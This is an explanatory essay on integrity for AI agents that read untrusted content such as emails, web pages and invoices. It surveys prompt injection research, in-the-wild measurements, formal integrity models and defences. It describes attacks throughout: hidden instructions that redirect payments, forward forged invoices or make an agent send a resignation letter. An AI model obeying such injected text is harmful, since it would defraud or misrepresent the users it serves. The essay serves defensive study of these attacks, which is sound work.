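# Input, processing and output integrity for AI agents that read untrusted content

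## How an AI agent comes to act on text written by strangers

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a user's task. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the host software, turns some of that text into actions, such as running a search, opening a file, sending an email or moving money. Companies sell agents that sort mail, browse the web, write code and answer customers. Almost all of this work involves reading text that neither the user nor the agent's maker wrote. Some of those writers are hostile, and text that an agent reads during a task can change what it does next.

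### The loop

An AI office assistant might have tools to read and send mail, search company files and the web, and make payments. Its user types one request, asking it to pay the supplier's invoice if the invoice matches the order.

The host software first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. At the start, this contains standing instructions from the operator (the company that deployed the assistant), a description of each tool, and the user's request. The model reads the context and writes a tool call, a structured request containing a tool's name and its arguments. For example, it might call the mail search tool with the supplier's name and the word "invoice". The host software runs the search and adds the results to the end of the context. Anything that reaches the agent this way, from outside and during the task, is an observation. The model then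 reads the whole context again and picks the next step. It opens the most likely email, looks up the order, and compares quantities and prices. If they agree, it calls the payment tool with an account number, an amount and a reference. The loop ends when the model writes an ordinary reply to the user instead of another tool call.

The agent copied the account number, which the user never typed, from the emailed invoice, and relied on the same invoice to judge that it matched the order. People want agents that can take a short request and fill in the details from whatever they find. But this lets the supplier, or anyone who can impersonate the supplier, write some of the information the agent uses to make the payment.

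An observation counts as untrusted content when someone other than the user or the operator could have written or altered it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the agent in the company's web browser, lists emails and attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages as sources of such content. Code repositories are another source, as are tool replies, even when the tool itself is trustworthy. For example, a query to a firm's own supplier database returns whatever the supplier typed into a form. Some agents also keep a memory, a set of notes that carries over from one task to the next. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) includes test emails that try to plant a false fact there, such as a claim that the user's daily transfer limit has gone up. Where several agents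 work together, each reads messages from others that may have been reading pages on the open web.

### Prompt injection

In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, would abandon a translation task if the sentence it was given to translate contained an instruction to do something else. A day later, Willison (2022) named this prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and argued that it was a security hole, because developers were already building products that appended a user's text to a prewritten prompt. The term now covers any attack in which a model follows instructions in text that its designers meant it to treat as data.

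Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A vulnerable program builds a database command by pasting in a username. If an attacker enters a username that contains another command, the database runs that too. Programmers reliably prevent this by sending the command and the username separately. The database parses the command before it handles the username, so nothing in the username can change the command. Willison hoped language models could have a similar separation between instructions and data, but by April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, with the current architecture. One OpenAI model already accepted an instruction and an input in separate fields, and injections in the input field still worked.

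An AI agent can act on a stranger's text because its language model takes in everything as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text converted to numbers. The host software may store the operator's instructions, the user's request and the supplier's email in three different places, but it joins them into one sequence before the model runs. Special tokens mark where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. However, no separate component reads these markers first and ensures that the rest of the sequence is treated only as data, as a database does with a username. The same network processes the markers, the request and the email together, and whatever it has learned about following instructions can apply to any of them. How well a trained model tells them apart has to be measured, and it varies from model to model.

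The agent also cannot ignore every instruction it finds in an email. A genuine invoice may ask the customer to quote a reference number with the payment, and a good assistant would include it.

In Goodside's example, the user supplied the hostile text. This is direct prompt injection, and it mostly lets people misuse a system they already have access to. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker leaves text where someone else's application will retrieve it, without ever using the application, and the application's user becomes the victim. The researchers demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, on code-completion tools and on applications they had built themselves. When Bing Chat was open in a browser's sidebar, instructions in a web page could steer the model even when the user could not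 see them. The researchers compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code from a stranger.

Greshake and colleagues also separated two ways of delivering the text. An attacker can plant it in a public place and wait for a search to bring it up, perhaps after raising its ranking. The attacker can also send it to a chosen victim, most obviously by email, which arrives whether or not the victim asked for it. Indirect injection is the case that matters for agents that read mail, and it is what most writers on agents now mean by "prompt injection."

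### What the attacker can do

Researchers usually assume that the attacker can only write content that the agent will read. The attacker cannot change the user's request or the operator's instructions, cannot alter the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and has not broken into the host software. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest, applied these limits. Participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it issue an unauthorised tool call. A criminal who has taken over a supplier's real mailbox still fits this threat model, because they can only send the agent messages, even though the messages now come from the right address.

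An attacker with only one power can still do a lot by using it repeatedly. The contestants in *LLMail-Inject* could revise their emails after each failure, and a real attacker can often practice on a copy of the same product. OpenAI automated this process for its own testing by training a language model to write injections. The model tried each draft on a simulated victim and learned from the victim's reasoning and actions, which outsiders cannot see in full. One of the resulting attacks began with a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated its contents as authoritative, and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the reply.

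In the invoice case, an attacker has something to gain at every step. A forged invoice may be enough if it appears above the real one in the search results. Changing the account number in an otherwise accurate invoice would also work. When the agent compares the invoice with the order, a sentence about an agreed surcharge could cause it to miss that the totals differ. A hidden command might redirect the payment or make the agent use its mail tool to send the firm's price list to a competitor. A line about "new bank details" in the agent's memory would also affect next month's invoice. Some attackers may only want the payment to fail. Greshake and colleagues list a wider range of attacks, including worms, which are messages that make a mail-reading model send copies of the same message to other people.

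Several of these are not prompt injections. A forged account number, for example, is false data, and an agent that pays into that account is following only its user's instructions.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

For some years the evidence for this came from demonstrations. By 2026 researchers had counted cases on the open web and sampled real inboxes, though headlines often overstated their findings.

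Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) report the largest count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections, and found 27,860 matches. After they removed tutorials, news articles and similar material, 12,075 remained on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387. Most of these instructions to machines are invisible to human visitors.

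Few of these injections are attempts at theft. Site operators had planted four in five of the Common Crawl cases. The most common type told the model to produce rubbish, such as strings of random numbers. Thousands more forbade the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, or tried to make a bot reveal itself. About 1,500 tried to promote a product, a source or a job candidate, and just 13 tried to extract secrets. Khodayari and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between site owners and the automated systems that harvest their pages. When they had 13 models summarise a sample of the pages, the models seldom complied with the injections; the highest rate was 8%, for small models given plain text. The count of injections is a minimum, because phrase-matching misses those in other languages or unfamiliar wording, and Common Crawl would have missed hostile text that a site shows only to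 AI agents.

Google ran a similar search and reported in April 2026 that malicious injections in the archive had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not give the underlying counts, so the rise could be from a very small base. Its analysts found little sophistication and many pranks and experiments by individual site owners.

Security companies have found more malicious examples. In March 2026, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, published a dozen cases, including a page that told agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account and a scam advert with 24 separate injections aimed at AI systems that vet adverts. The team knew of no confirmed case in which this second kind of attack had got past a working advert checker. Attempts at unauthorised transactions made up 6.2% of Unit 42's detections, but it again gave no total number of detections.

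At least one report of a second set of payment scams overstated what the original research found. In July 2026 the trade press covered two campaigns against AI agents (for example, Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*), based on a post of the same title by the security company Zscaler. One campaign used a fake documentation page that told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key or send a small sum in cryptocurrency. Zscaler built its own agent, gave it a payment tool with no spending limit and no real money, and ran it with 26 different models. Four of them paid. Zscaler did not show that the campaigns had cost users money, although anyone who read only OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, would conclude that they had. The scammer's wallet had received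 payments, but they were larger than the page asked for, and Zscaler suspected they came from earlier schemes. A Zscaler director told SC Media that the price might have been set low deliberately, to avoid fraud alerts and stay within the limits that people set for their agents.

The reports also overlap. A site posing as a runners' blog is one of Unit 42's dozen cases and is also on Zscaler's list of sites connected to the fake documentation page, so adding up the vendors' findings would count it twice.

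Email is harder to survey, because no public archive of inboxes exists. Scholten and Filar (June 2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections their company, Sublime Security, was seeing in real mail targeted AI security scanners. The sender wants the scanner to pass a phishing message as harmless so that a human will open it. This kind of attack doesn't require an assistant with tools. Automated counts can mislead here as well. Microsoft (2026) looked for hidden injections in email by searching for a range of invisible characters that can carry text. An early version of the search also matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. Hits on the refined version jumped in February because ordinary financial phishing was using the characters to evade spam filters.

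Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports research on emails aimed at AI assistants, which the security company Barracuda published on 7 October. Barracuda analysed a campaign whose messages carried a malicious attachment for the human reader and hidden text that could make an AI assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent. Its other examples included an invoice email with hidden instructions for the summarising model to add a fake priority task to change the vendor's payment details. Barracuda did not say how common such emails were.

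The closest match to the invoice case came two weeks later, on 26 October, when Sublime Security published an account of emails sent mostly to financial controllers. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) gives the details. The emails had invoices for around $88,000, a forged reply chain and a discount about to expire. Each also contained instructions in invisible characters for any agent reading it to forward the email, with its PDF, to what looked like the accounts-payable address of the target's own company. Forwarding an email is a routine task, but here it would put a fraudulent invoice in the payment queue, sent from a colleague's mailbox. When Sublime tried the message on several models, some did not reveal the hidden text, some repeated it in their summaries, and some recognised the injection and advised reporting the email. Trent describes no company whose agent forwarded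 the invoice, and considers the technique still experimental.

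## What integrity means for data, for reasoning and for actions

A stranger's email can give an agent a false account number, persuade it that a bill matches an order when it doesn't, or make it send money that nobody asked it to send. In computer security, all three are failures of integrity, the property that nobody has improperly altered or influenced data, a computation or an action. The idea is decades older than AI agents. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as improper, and people who write about agents still disagree about it.

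### Integrity before AI agents

In the 1970s the US Air Force was funding a computer that people with different security clearances could safely share. Its designers had rules to stop secrets from leaking, but Kenneth Biba pointed out in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) that those rules did not address sabotage. One of his examples was a database of interstate transport routes, which anyone may read. Military planners would rely on it in an emergency, so few people should be able to change it. Biba gave every program and every file an integrity level, separate from its secrecy level. A file's level depended on how much harm a malicious change could do, and a program's level depended mainly on how trustworthy its user was.

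An attacker can sabotage a system directly, for example by overwriting a file, or indirectly, by supplying contaminated data that a trusted program then uses, as in indirect prompt injection. Biba compared direct sabotage to a knife attack and indirect sabotage to poison in someone's food. To stop indirect sabotage, he wrote, a system has to track where a piece of information originally came from and the path it has taken since.

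His best-known policy, strict integrity, does this with two main rules. A program *s* may read a file *o* only if the file's integrity level is at least as high as the program's (*i(s) ≤ i(o)*), and may change it only if the file's level is no higher than the program's (*i(o) ≤ i(s)*). If information passes from file to file through a chain of programs, the level can therefore only stay the same or fall at each step, so low-integrity data cannot influence high-integrity data.

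Strict integrity severely limits what an agent can do. An office assistant trusted to make payments, for example, could not open a supplier's email at all. Biba also described a "low-water mark" policy, in which a program may read anything but drops to the level of the least trustworthy thing it has read. The assistant could then open the email, but would lose the payment tool as soon as it did. Biba thought this policy worked badly in practice, because a program could lock itself out of files it needed and regain access only by restarting. His third option, the ring policy, lets a program read anything and keep its level, but makes the program responsible for checking what it reads. An AI agent with no special defences works in roughly this way, and relies on a language model to do the checking.

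Ten years later, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that research had served the military's interest in secrecy and neglected what businesses needed. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, on a meeting in October 1987, lists the three elements of their alternative: well-formed transactions, separation of duties and an audit trail. A well-formed transaction is a procedure that someone has certified to leave the data in a valid state. For example, a bookkeeper has to change the ledger through a posting procedure that debits one account and credits another, and cannot simply type in a new balance. Purdue University's lecture slides, *Integrity*, emphasise that this rule binds authorised users too. Separation of duties means, for example, that whoever enters a supplier's bank details should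 not also approve the payment.

Clark and Wilson's model allows for outside data, which strict integrity shuts out. A certified procedure can take an unchecked value and either turn it into a valid record or reject it. For agents, the equivalent is endorsement, a deliberate, checked decision to treat an untrusted value as trusted for one purpose. For instance, software might look up an invoice's account number in the firm's register of suppliers and block the payment if the number isn't there. Without something like this, the office assistant has neither certified procedures nor separate duties, because one model reads the bill, decides whether it is correct and orders the payment.

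### An adversary inside the loop

The division into input, processing and output comes from *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2025). John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, used the loop in the title to describe how a fighter pilot repeatedly observes, orients (makes sense of what he sees), decides and acts. Boyd advised getting through the loop faster than the enemy. Raghavan and Schneier argue that speed doesn't help an AI agent whose enemy supplies its observations. Physics limits how an enemy can fool a pilot's radar, but an attacker can write anything in the text an agent reads. An agent also can't avoid the problem by keeping adversaries out, because the useful information is on the open web.

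They find risks at every step. When the agent observes, it may meet prompt injections, false sensor readings or images designed to fool a vision system. Its orientation depends on its training and its context, and an attacker may have poisoned the training data months before deployment. Decisions can go wrong because someone tampered with the model through further training or because the model learned the wrong objective. When the agent acts, an attacker may hijack the action or confuse the agent about what a tool does, and each tool call relies on all the earlier steps having gone well.

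This list mixes attacks that happen during a task, attacks that happen long before it, and a problem that needs no attacker, which is that a model can learn the wrong objective. Raghavan and Schneier call for new systems of input, processing and output integrity without defining the three. They focus more on whether current models can have integrity at all, and they suggest that an agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure. They want "semantic integrity", which would cover an agent's interpretation of data as well as the data itself. A checksum, a short number computed from a file, can reveal that an email has changed since someone sent it, but no comparable test exists for a model's interpretation of the email.

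Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer had defined four kinds of integrity a few months earlier, in *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* (August 2025), but output integrity was not one of them. Input integrity is the quality and authenticity of data entering a system, and processing integrity is the correct transformation of inputs into outputs. Storage integrity means that information stays correct while a system keeps or transmits it. Contextual integrity means that information flows only in ways that fit the setting it came from. A smart speaker that turned family conversations into advertising profiles would violate contextual integrity.

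These definitions are too broad for studying attacks on agents. Schneier and Ottenheimer's examples include the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself in 1996 after a number overflowed. Their *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* (March 2025) extends integrity to the accuracy, completeness and quality of data, which makes any mistake an integrity failure. They also classify prompt injection as a failure of input integrity, but it is only sometimes one. For example, a dishonest supplier can hide a command in a real invoice and send it from its own address. The mail system delivers exactly what the supplier wrote and the agent identifies the sender correctly, so the first failure occurs when the agent obeys the command.

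### Working definitions

An observation has *input integrity* if it comes from the source the agent attributes it to and nobody has altered it without authority on the way. An impostor's invoice lacks input integrity. Even if the agent copies the account number correctly, compares the invoice with the order sensibly and pays exactly once, as the user asked, the money still goes to the impostor.

*Processing integrity* concerns the agent's reasoning. Untrusted content may supply facts and evidence for the task, but it may not change the agent's goals, give instructions the user hasn't authorized it to give, or sway the agent's assessment by means irrelevant to the question. Suppose the real supplier bills 10% more than the order and adds that its invoices have passed every audit for ten years. If that claim leads the agent to tell the user that the bill matches the order, the agent's reasoning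 has failed even though the data is authentic.

An action has *output integrity* if the user or operator has authorised it, including its target and arguments, and the tool does what the call specifies. A payment lacks output integrity if the agent reads a genuine invoice, judges it correctly and calls the payment tool with the right account number, but a tampered payment plug-in substitutes another.

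In Boyd's OODA loop, input integrity applies to observing, processing integrity to orienting and deciding, and output integrity to acting. Storage integrity doesn't need a separate definition, because a note in the agent's memory is an output of one task and an input to the next.

Real attacks often break more than one kind of integrity. When an agent obeys a hidden command to make a second payment, its processing has already failed, but an output check can still prevent the loss. But an output check that only verifies that the user wanted to pay this supplier will approve a payment to an impostor, because it relies on the same false invoice as the agent.

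### Secrecy, accuracy and the model's own goals

Confidentiality is about who learns something, and integrity is about who changes or influences it. Purdue University's slides on Biba note that a program can't leak a secret it has never read, but it can introduce bad data without reading anything. Keeping a program away from sensitive files therefore protects secrets but does much less for integrity. One attack can damage both. For example, if a command in an invoice makes the agent send the firm's price list to a competitor, a failure of integrity causes a loss of confidentiality.

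Data can be authentic and unaltered but still inaccurate, as when a clerk at the supplier types £1,500 instead of £1,050 on an invoice. A model that misreads the figure without an attacker's interference has also made an ordinary error. Reducing such errors is worthwhile but won't stop an attacker, because an agent can read a forged page perfectly and still be misled by it. Raghavan and Schneier make the same point about hallucination, in which a model invents facts. They argue that an agent can interpret all its inputs accurately and still be thoroughly corrupt.

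Integrity does not guarantee good behaviour either. Biba defined a system with integrity as one that people can trust to keep to "a well-defined code of behavior", and he explicitly made no claim about the quality of the code. A shopping assistant that follows its operator's instruction to favour the operator's own products, whatever it reads on the web, has integrity in this sense but may still serve its users badly. Conversely, *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a perfectly aligned model (one with exactly the goals its developers want) breaches security if it mistakes text in an email for a command from its user.

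The same researchers do count it as a security violation when an agent pursues its own goals, because nobody authorised those goals. That is reasonable if security covers everything an agent might do without permission. But a model that goes wrong without outside influence needs different remedies from one misled by a stranger's email, and better tracking of where data came from would do little to correct the first.

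### Four properties and a compiler

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, divide the problem differently, starting from an analogy with compilers. A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions that a machine can run, and it is correct if the translation preserves the program's meaning. CompCert, a C compiler, has a mathematical proof of this. An agent also translates, turning a request into a plan, the plan into tool calls, and those calls into operations on a computer. Qu and colleagues want a similar standard for agents, requiring their actions to faithfully reflect what the user intended.

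They trace every threat to one of two sources, untrusted data and untrusted tools, and derive four properties that must all hold.

| Property | What it requires | Closest part | A failure with the invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user | Processing and output | A hidden line orders a second payment and the agent makes it |
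| Judgment integrity | Manipulation irrelevant to the question does not change the agent's decision | Processing | Praise for the supplier's record leads the agent to accept a total that is too high |
| Data flow integrity | Values go only where their origin permits | Output | The agent includes the firm's confidential price list in its confirmation to the supplier |
| Tool integrity | A tool does what it declares and nothing else | Output, and input when the tool reports back | A payment plug-in pays the right sum and also copies the user's passwords to a stranger |

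Judgment integrity is the most useful addition. A system that inspects only tool calls will miss a biased assessment, because the agent may do nothing unauthorised. Qu and colleagues give the example of an AI reviewer that rates a paper too highly after reading that leading experts admire it.

They argue that the four properties are sufficient to stop an attacker from interfering, because together they cover everything an agent does. At each step, the agent reasons, constructs an action or executes one. Judgment integrity protects the reasoning. When constructing an action, the agent could pick a tool call the user didn't intend, which instruction integrity rules out, or fill in arguments from the wrong data, which data flow integrity rules out. Tool integrity protects the execution.

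An impostor's invoice can contain a false account number without any hidden command or flattery. If the agent pays it, the payment traces back to the user's instruction, so instruction integrity holds. The payment tool behaves exactly as declared. Data flow integrity, as Qu and colleagues mostly describe it, stops sensitive data from reaching the wrong people, and no sensitive data has leaked.

The last of the four properties, judgment integrity, requires the agent's decision to stay the same when an attacker adds something that doesn't change the correct answer. If "correct" means correct given the facts of the world, a forged number doesn't change whom the firm owes, so the agent must ignore it even if it has no way to know the number is forged. If "correct" means what a careful reader would conclude from the documents, the forged number does change the answer, so judgment integrity doesn't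 apply, and the agent can pay the thief without violating any of the four properties.

None of the four properties covers whether the input data is authentic, because the list of what an agent does starts with reasoning and treats reading as part of reasoning. The compiler analogy leaves this out too. A correctly compiled payroll program will still pay the wrong person if someone has altered the staff list, and the proof for CompCert does not rule this out.

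The definition from Qu and colleagues allows a stricter data-flow rule that could close the gap, such as requiring account numbers to come only from the firm's own supplier register. But the protection would then come from the register and whoever wrote the rule, and Qu and colleagues name the work of writing policies for every tool as the main limit of this approach.

The four properties still work well as a checklist. Qu and colleagues used them to rate eleven defences, six for agents in general and five for OpenClaw, an agent framework whose users install add-on "skills" written by strangers. They rated a defence "full" on a property if it provably enforces that property, and "partial" if it has a relevant mechanism that an attacker could get around. No defence is full on judgment or tool integrity. CaMeL, which fixes the agent's steps before it reads anything untrusted, is full on instruction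 and data flow integrity but does nothing for the other two. IronClaw, SeClaw and SecureClaw, all built for OpenClaw, are partial on all four. Qu and colleagues based these ratings on the designs and did not attack the systems, so a "partial" defence could be anything from a strong filter to one that fails at the first serious attack.

They answer the objection that no practical system could meet their standard by arguing that software verification researchers also set targets long before anyone could reach them for large programs. That's fair, but a standard for an agent that makes payments should rule out paying a forger.

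### Who gave the order

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026), which appeared two months before the paper by Qu and colleagues, proposes another four properties, based on authorisation. *Task alignment* means that the agent has permission to pursue its overall objective. *Action alignment* means that each action serves that objective. *Source authorisation* means that the agent follows instructions only from authenticated sources. *Data isolation* means that information moves only where permissions allow. Whether an action is secure therefore depends on its context, so "Delete this file" is routine when it comes from the file's owner but an attack when it comes from a web page.

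The July paper by the same group supports this with an exercise. One researcher went through all 45 injection tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, two widely used tests of agent security, and for each one thought of an ordinary situation in which a user would ask for the same thing. For example, a tenant might change the recipient of a recurring payment because the landlord's bank details have changed. So a filter that looks only at the requested action can't reliably separate attacks from legitimate requests. The exercise doesn't show how common the innocent cases are, and an unusual payment can still be a good reason to ask the user for confirmation.

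The March framework has no equivalent of judgment integrity. An agent that gives a glowing review after reading flattery has not followed a stranger's instructions and is still doing its task. Compromised tools also fit the framework awkwardly. Siu and colleagues classify them under task alignment because a false reply from a tool sends the agent off course. But in their example, a tampered shopping tool redirects an order to the attacker's address and returns a false confirmation, and the agent's record could look normal. Qu and colleagues' concept of tool integrity describes this failure more directly.

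In their March paper, Siu and colleagues are more cautious about sufficiency. They matched their properties to attacks in 87 papers but say they cannot prove the set complete. They also define the properties using "oracles", imaginary functions that always correctly answer questions such as which inputs acted as instructions for a given action. Real systems can only approximate these. Researchers cannot yet reliably trace a model's action to the sentence that caused it, and influence is a matter of degree. Qu and colleagues' instruction integrity also depends on such tracing.

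There is a more basic problem in the formal definition. Let *T* stand for task alignment, *A* for action alignment, *D* for data isolation, and *S* for the condition that every instruction the agent followed came from an authenticated source. Siu and colleagues define an action as secure when

*T* and *A* and (*S* or *A*) and *D*.

The "or *A*" allows for cases such as a user telling a cooking assistant to follow an online recipe. The user wants the assistant to obey the recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F, although the website is not an authenticated source. But "*S* or *A*" is true whenever *A* is true, so the formula reduces to *T* and *A* and *D*, and source authorisation makes no difference.

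This contradicts an example in the same paper. The user asks the assistant to order ingredients, and the recipe page includes an instruction to use a particular payment method. Siu and colleagues say that both kinds of alignment hold, since paying serves the task. Their formula classes the purchase as secure, but they say that security fails because only the user may choose how to pay.

In the July version, Siu and colleagues avoid this by defining indirect prompt injection as a violation of source authorisation alone, whether or not the action helps with the task. This definition covers the payment method. Taken literally, it also covers a genuine invoice that asks the customer to quote a reference number, unless the user's request counts as permission to follow it. Qu and colleagues say it can, because when a user delegates trust to outside content, actions based on that content have authority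 within the scope of the delegation. But they give no method for working out the scope. A request to "pay the supplier's invoice" surely authorises the agent to use the reference number on the invoice. It also seems to authorise payment to whatever account is listed there, so a forger would need to change only the account details.

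## Input integrity: authentic, unaltered and true are different things

The best time to catch a forged account number is before the model reads the invoice, and ordinary software can do some of the checking. A full check establishes whether the invoice came from the supplier, whether anyone altered it on the way, whether its contents are true, and whether it is safe to read, meaning its text won't change the agent's goal.

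Input integrity covers only origin and alteration. An invoice can come from its stated sender, arrive unaltered, and still be false or dangerous. Whether it is dangerous also depends on what reads it. A hidden command does nothing to an accounting program that extracts only the total, but it may take over an agent that reads the whole text.

In a 2025 essay, also published on the blog Schneier on Security, Schneier and Ottenheimer recommend authenticating sources, cryptographically signing sensor data and comparing different input channels. Authentication and signing address where data came from and whether it was altered, and comparison can help show whether it is true, but none of these measures makes a text safe for an agent to read.

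### What a signature establishes

A digital signature uses two mathematically linked keys. The supplier keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. To sign an invoice, the supplier's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one digit of the file changes, and uses the private key to create a signature from that hash. The customer's software hashes the file it received and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches that hash. A match means someone holding the supplier's private key signed exactly this file. If a thief has since replaced the account number, the check fails.

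The customer also has to know that the public key is the supplier's. Otherwise a thief could sign a forged invoice with a different key, and the signature would still verify against that key. The two firms may have exchanged keys earlier, or a certificate authority, an organisation that checks identities, may vouch for the supplier's key.

Many invoices aren't signed, but the emails that carry them often are. The "From" line of an email is text, so anyone can type the supplier's address there. Three standards deal with this. Under SPF, the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @) publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. Under DKIM, the sending server signs the message body and some of the headers, and the receiver finds the public key in the domain's public records. DMARC requires the domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the one in the "From" line, and lets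 the domain's owner ask receivers to reject messages that fail. Only DKIM can show that a message was altered, and none of the three identifies the person who wrote it. A thief who registers a domain that differs from the supplier's by one letter can still pass all three checks.

Content credentials are signed records of the origin and edits of a photograph, video or document. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or editing program attaches this record to the file and includes a hash of the content. Many websites strip the record when someone uploads a file, so a missing credential is not evidence of forgery. A valid credential can also mislead. If a thief prints a forged invoice and photographs it with a camera that signs its pictures, the credential correctly shows that a real camera took the photograph.

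The host software has to run these checks because a model can't verify a signature by reading an email. The model might also be misled by a statement in the email that the sender has passed verification.

### Genuine messages that mislead

Suppose a criminal gets the password to the supplier's mailbox and sends an invoice from it. The supplier's server signs the email as usual, and SPF, DKIM and DMARC all pass. The invoice has input integrity if the agent concludes only that it came from the supplier's server, but not if the agent concludes that the supplier wrote it. An agent that treats the signature as proof of authorship is assuming that only the supplier has the password.

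The emails that Sublime Security described contained forged reply chains. A DKIM signature covers quoted replies only as part of the latest sender's message, so it is not evidence that the people quoted wrote them. If an agent had forwarded one of these emails, the forwarded copy could have carried a valid signature from the company's own domain.

When a trusted website displays a stranger's comment, the encrypted connection shows that the page came from the site and that nobody altered it on the way, but the page still contains whatever the stranger typed. An agent that attributes the whole page to the site would be wrong about who wrote the comment. Marketplace sellers can likewise write the product names in a retailer's database, where Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, planted injections to test detection software. To handle such cases, the host software needs a record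 of who wrote each field or passage, which many sites don't supply.

A true statement can mislead. A supplier who has overcharged by 10% might add, truthfully, that steel prices rose by 10% in the spring. If the order fixed the price in January, the rise is irrelevant, but the agent may accept it as an explanation. A supplier could also resend a genuine invoice that the firm has already paid. The invoice's signature may still be valid, so the firm has to check its payment records to catch the duplicate.

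### Corroboration and its limits

A second source helps only if the attacker doesn't control it as well. If an attacker has a 10% chance of faking each of two independent sources, the chance of faking both is 1%. If the same break-in gives control of both, the chance is still 10%.

The firm's register of suppliers is an independent source for checking the invoice, provided that an employee confirmed the account by calling a number from the original contract. If someone later updated the register from an email, checking it only shows what was in that email. The phone number printed at the top of the invoice and earlier emails from the same mailbox are not independent sources either.

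An agent that searches the web has a harder time, because it takes its sources from whatever the search returns. Wang, Liu and colleagues measured how much damage forged pages could do in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (November 2026). They built a private search engine over 197 million web documents and gave it to agents running on five models: Qwen-Turbo, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5.1. The agents answered 100 questions from each of three standard sets, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. For each question, an attacking model wrote a forged document, which the software added to the search results if it ranked among the top five.

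The researchers compared three attacks. FactSwap replaces the key fact in a real document. AuthChain writes a new document designed to rank well and persuade. The third attack, the researchers' own, uses a language model that analyzes which forgeries worked, rewrites its strategies and keeps the best over several rounds.

A second model read each agent's full record and judged whether the agent had relied on the forgery. Two people and two other models checked 100 of these judgements, and each agreed with 96 or 97 of them. The table gives averages over the five models and three question sets. For the evolving attack, it covers only the first round, before the agents had any description of the attack's strategies.

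| Attack | Right answer without false evidence | Forgery used as evidence | No answer, because of the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | – | – |
| FactSwap | 64% | 9% | 12% |
| AuthChain | 41% | 51% | 5% |
| Evolving attack | 20% | 27% | 48% |

The evolving attack did the most damage overall, mainly by creating contradictions that the agents couldn't resolve, but AuthChain was almost twice as good at getting them to believe a forgery. The difference matters for a payment agent because stopping to ask a human about conflicting account numbers is usually better than paying the wrong one. FactSwap's weak results are less reassuring than they look, because the agents could often find the correct fact in other documents, whereas an agent may have only one copy of an invoice.

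The third column includes some right answers. An agent can accept a forged document as evidence and still reach the correct conclusion, for example because a later search corrects the error. Wang and colleagues count this as a successful attack. A test that marked only final answers would score such an agent as reliable, even though the agent accepted the forgery and might reach a wrong conclusion next time.

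Under attack, some agents would have done better without searching. Qwen3-Max answered 74% of one question set correctly from memory. With search and under the evolving attack, it answered 20% correctly without using false evidence, and it used the false evidence in another 20% of cases. Even if all of the latter were correct, its accuracy would have been only 40%.

When the researchers warned the agents by describing the current attack strategies, GLM-5.1's score for untainted right answers on the same question set rose from 30% to 82%, but DeepSeek-V3.2's stayed at 11%.

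The experiment favoured the attacker. The attacking model knew the question and the correct answer, the software boosted the forgery's ranking by adding the question to its text, and the researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning. None of the five models was among the strongest available by then. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how a current commercial agent would behave on the open web.

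One strategy that emerged from the evolving attack was to write several fake documents that appear to confirm one another. An agent that only counts sources would become more confident as the attacker wrote more of them. The researchers also tried RobustRAG, a defence that draws a separate answer from each document and combines the answers, so that one forgery can't influence how the model reads the rest. RobustRAG reduced the damage moderately, but this kind of defence depends on the attacker's documents being a minority of the search results.

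### Screening for injected instructions

Developers often put a detector between the tools and the agent to judge whether a text is safe to read. The detector is usually a small language model trained on examples that people or other models have labelled as clean or injected. It scores each new text, and the host software blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold.

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) detects injected instructions less directly, by exploiting a model's vulnerability to them. It prompts a separate model to repeat a secret key, such as seven random letters, and to ignore the text that follows. If the key is missing from the reply, the text has probably interfered with the request, so DataSentinel flags the text.

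An ordinary model would often resist the injection and repeat the key, so the researchers trained theirs to be easier to distract. An algorithm searched for injections that would hijack the agent's model but still let the detecting model repeat the key. The researchers then trained the detecting model to stop repeating the key on those texts but still repeat it on clean ones. Three rounds of this took about three hours on one graphics card. In their tests, false alarms were close to zero and the detector missed at most 7% of known attacks.

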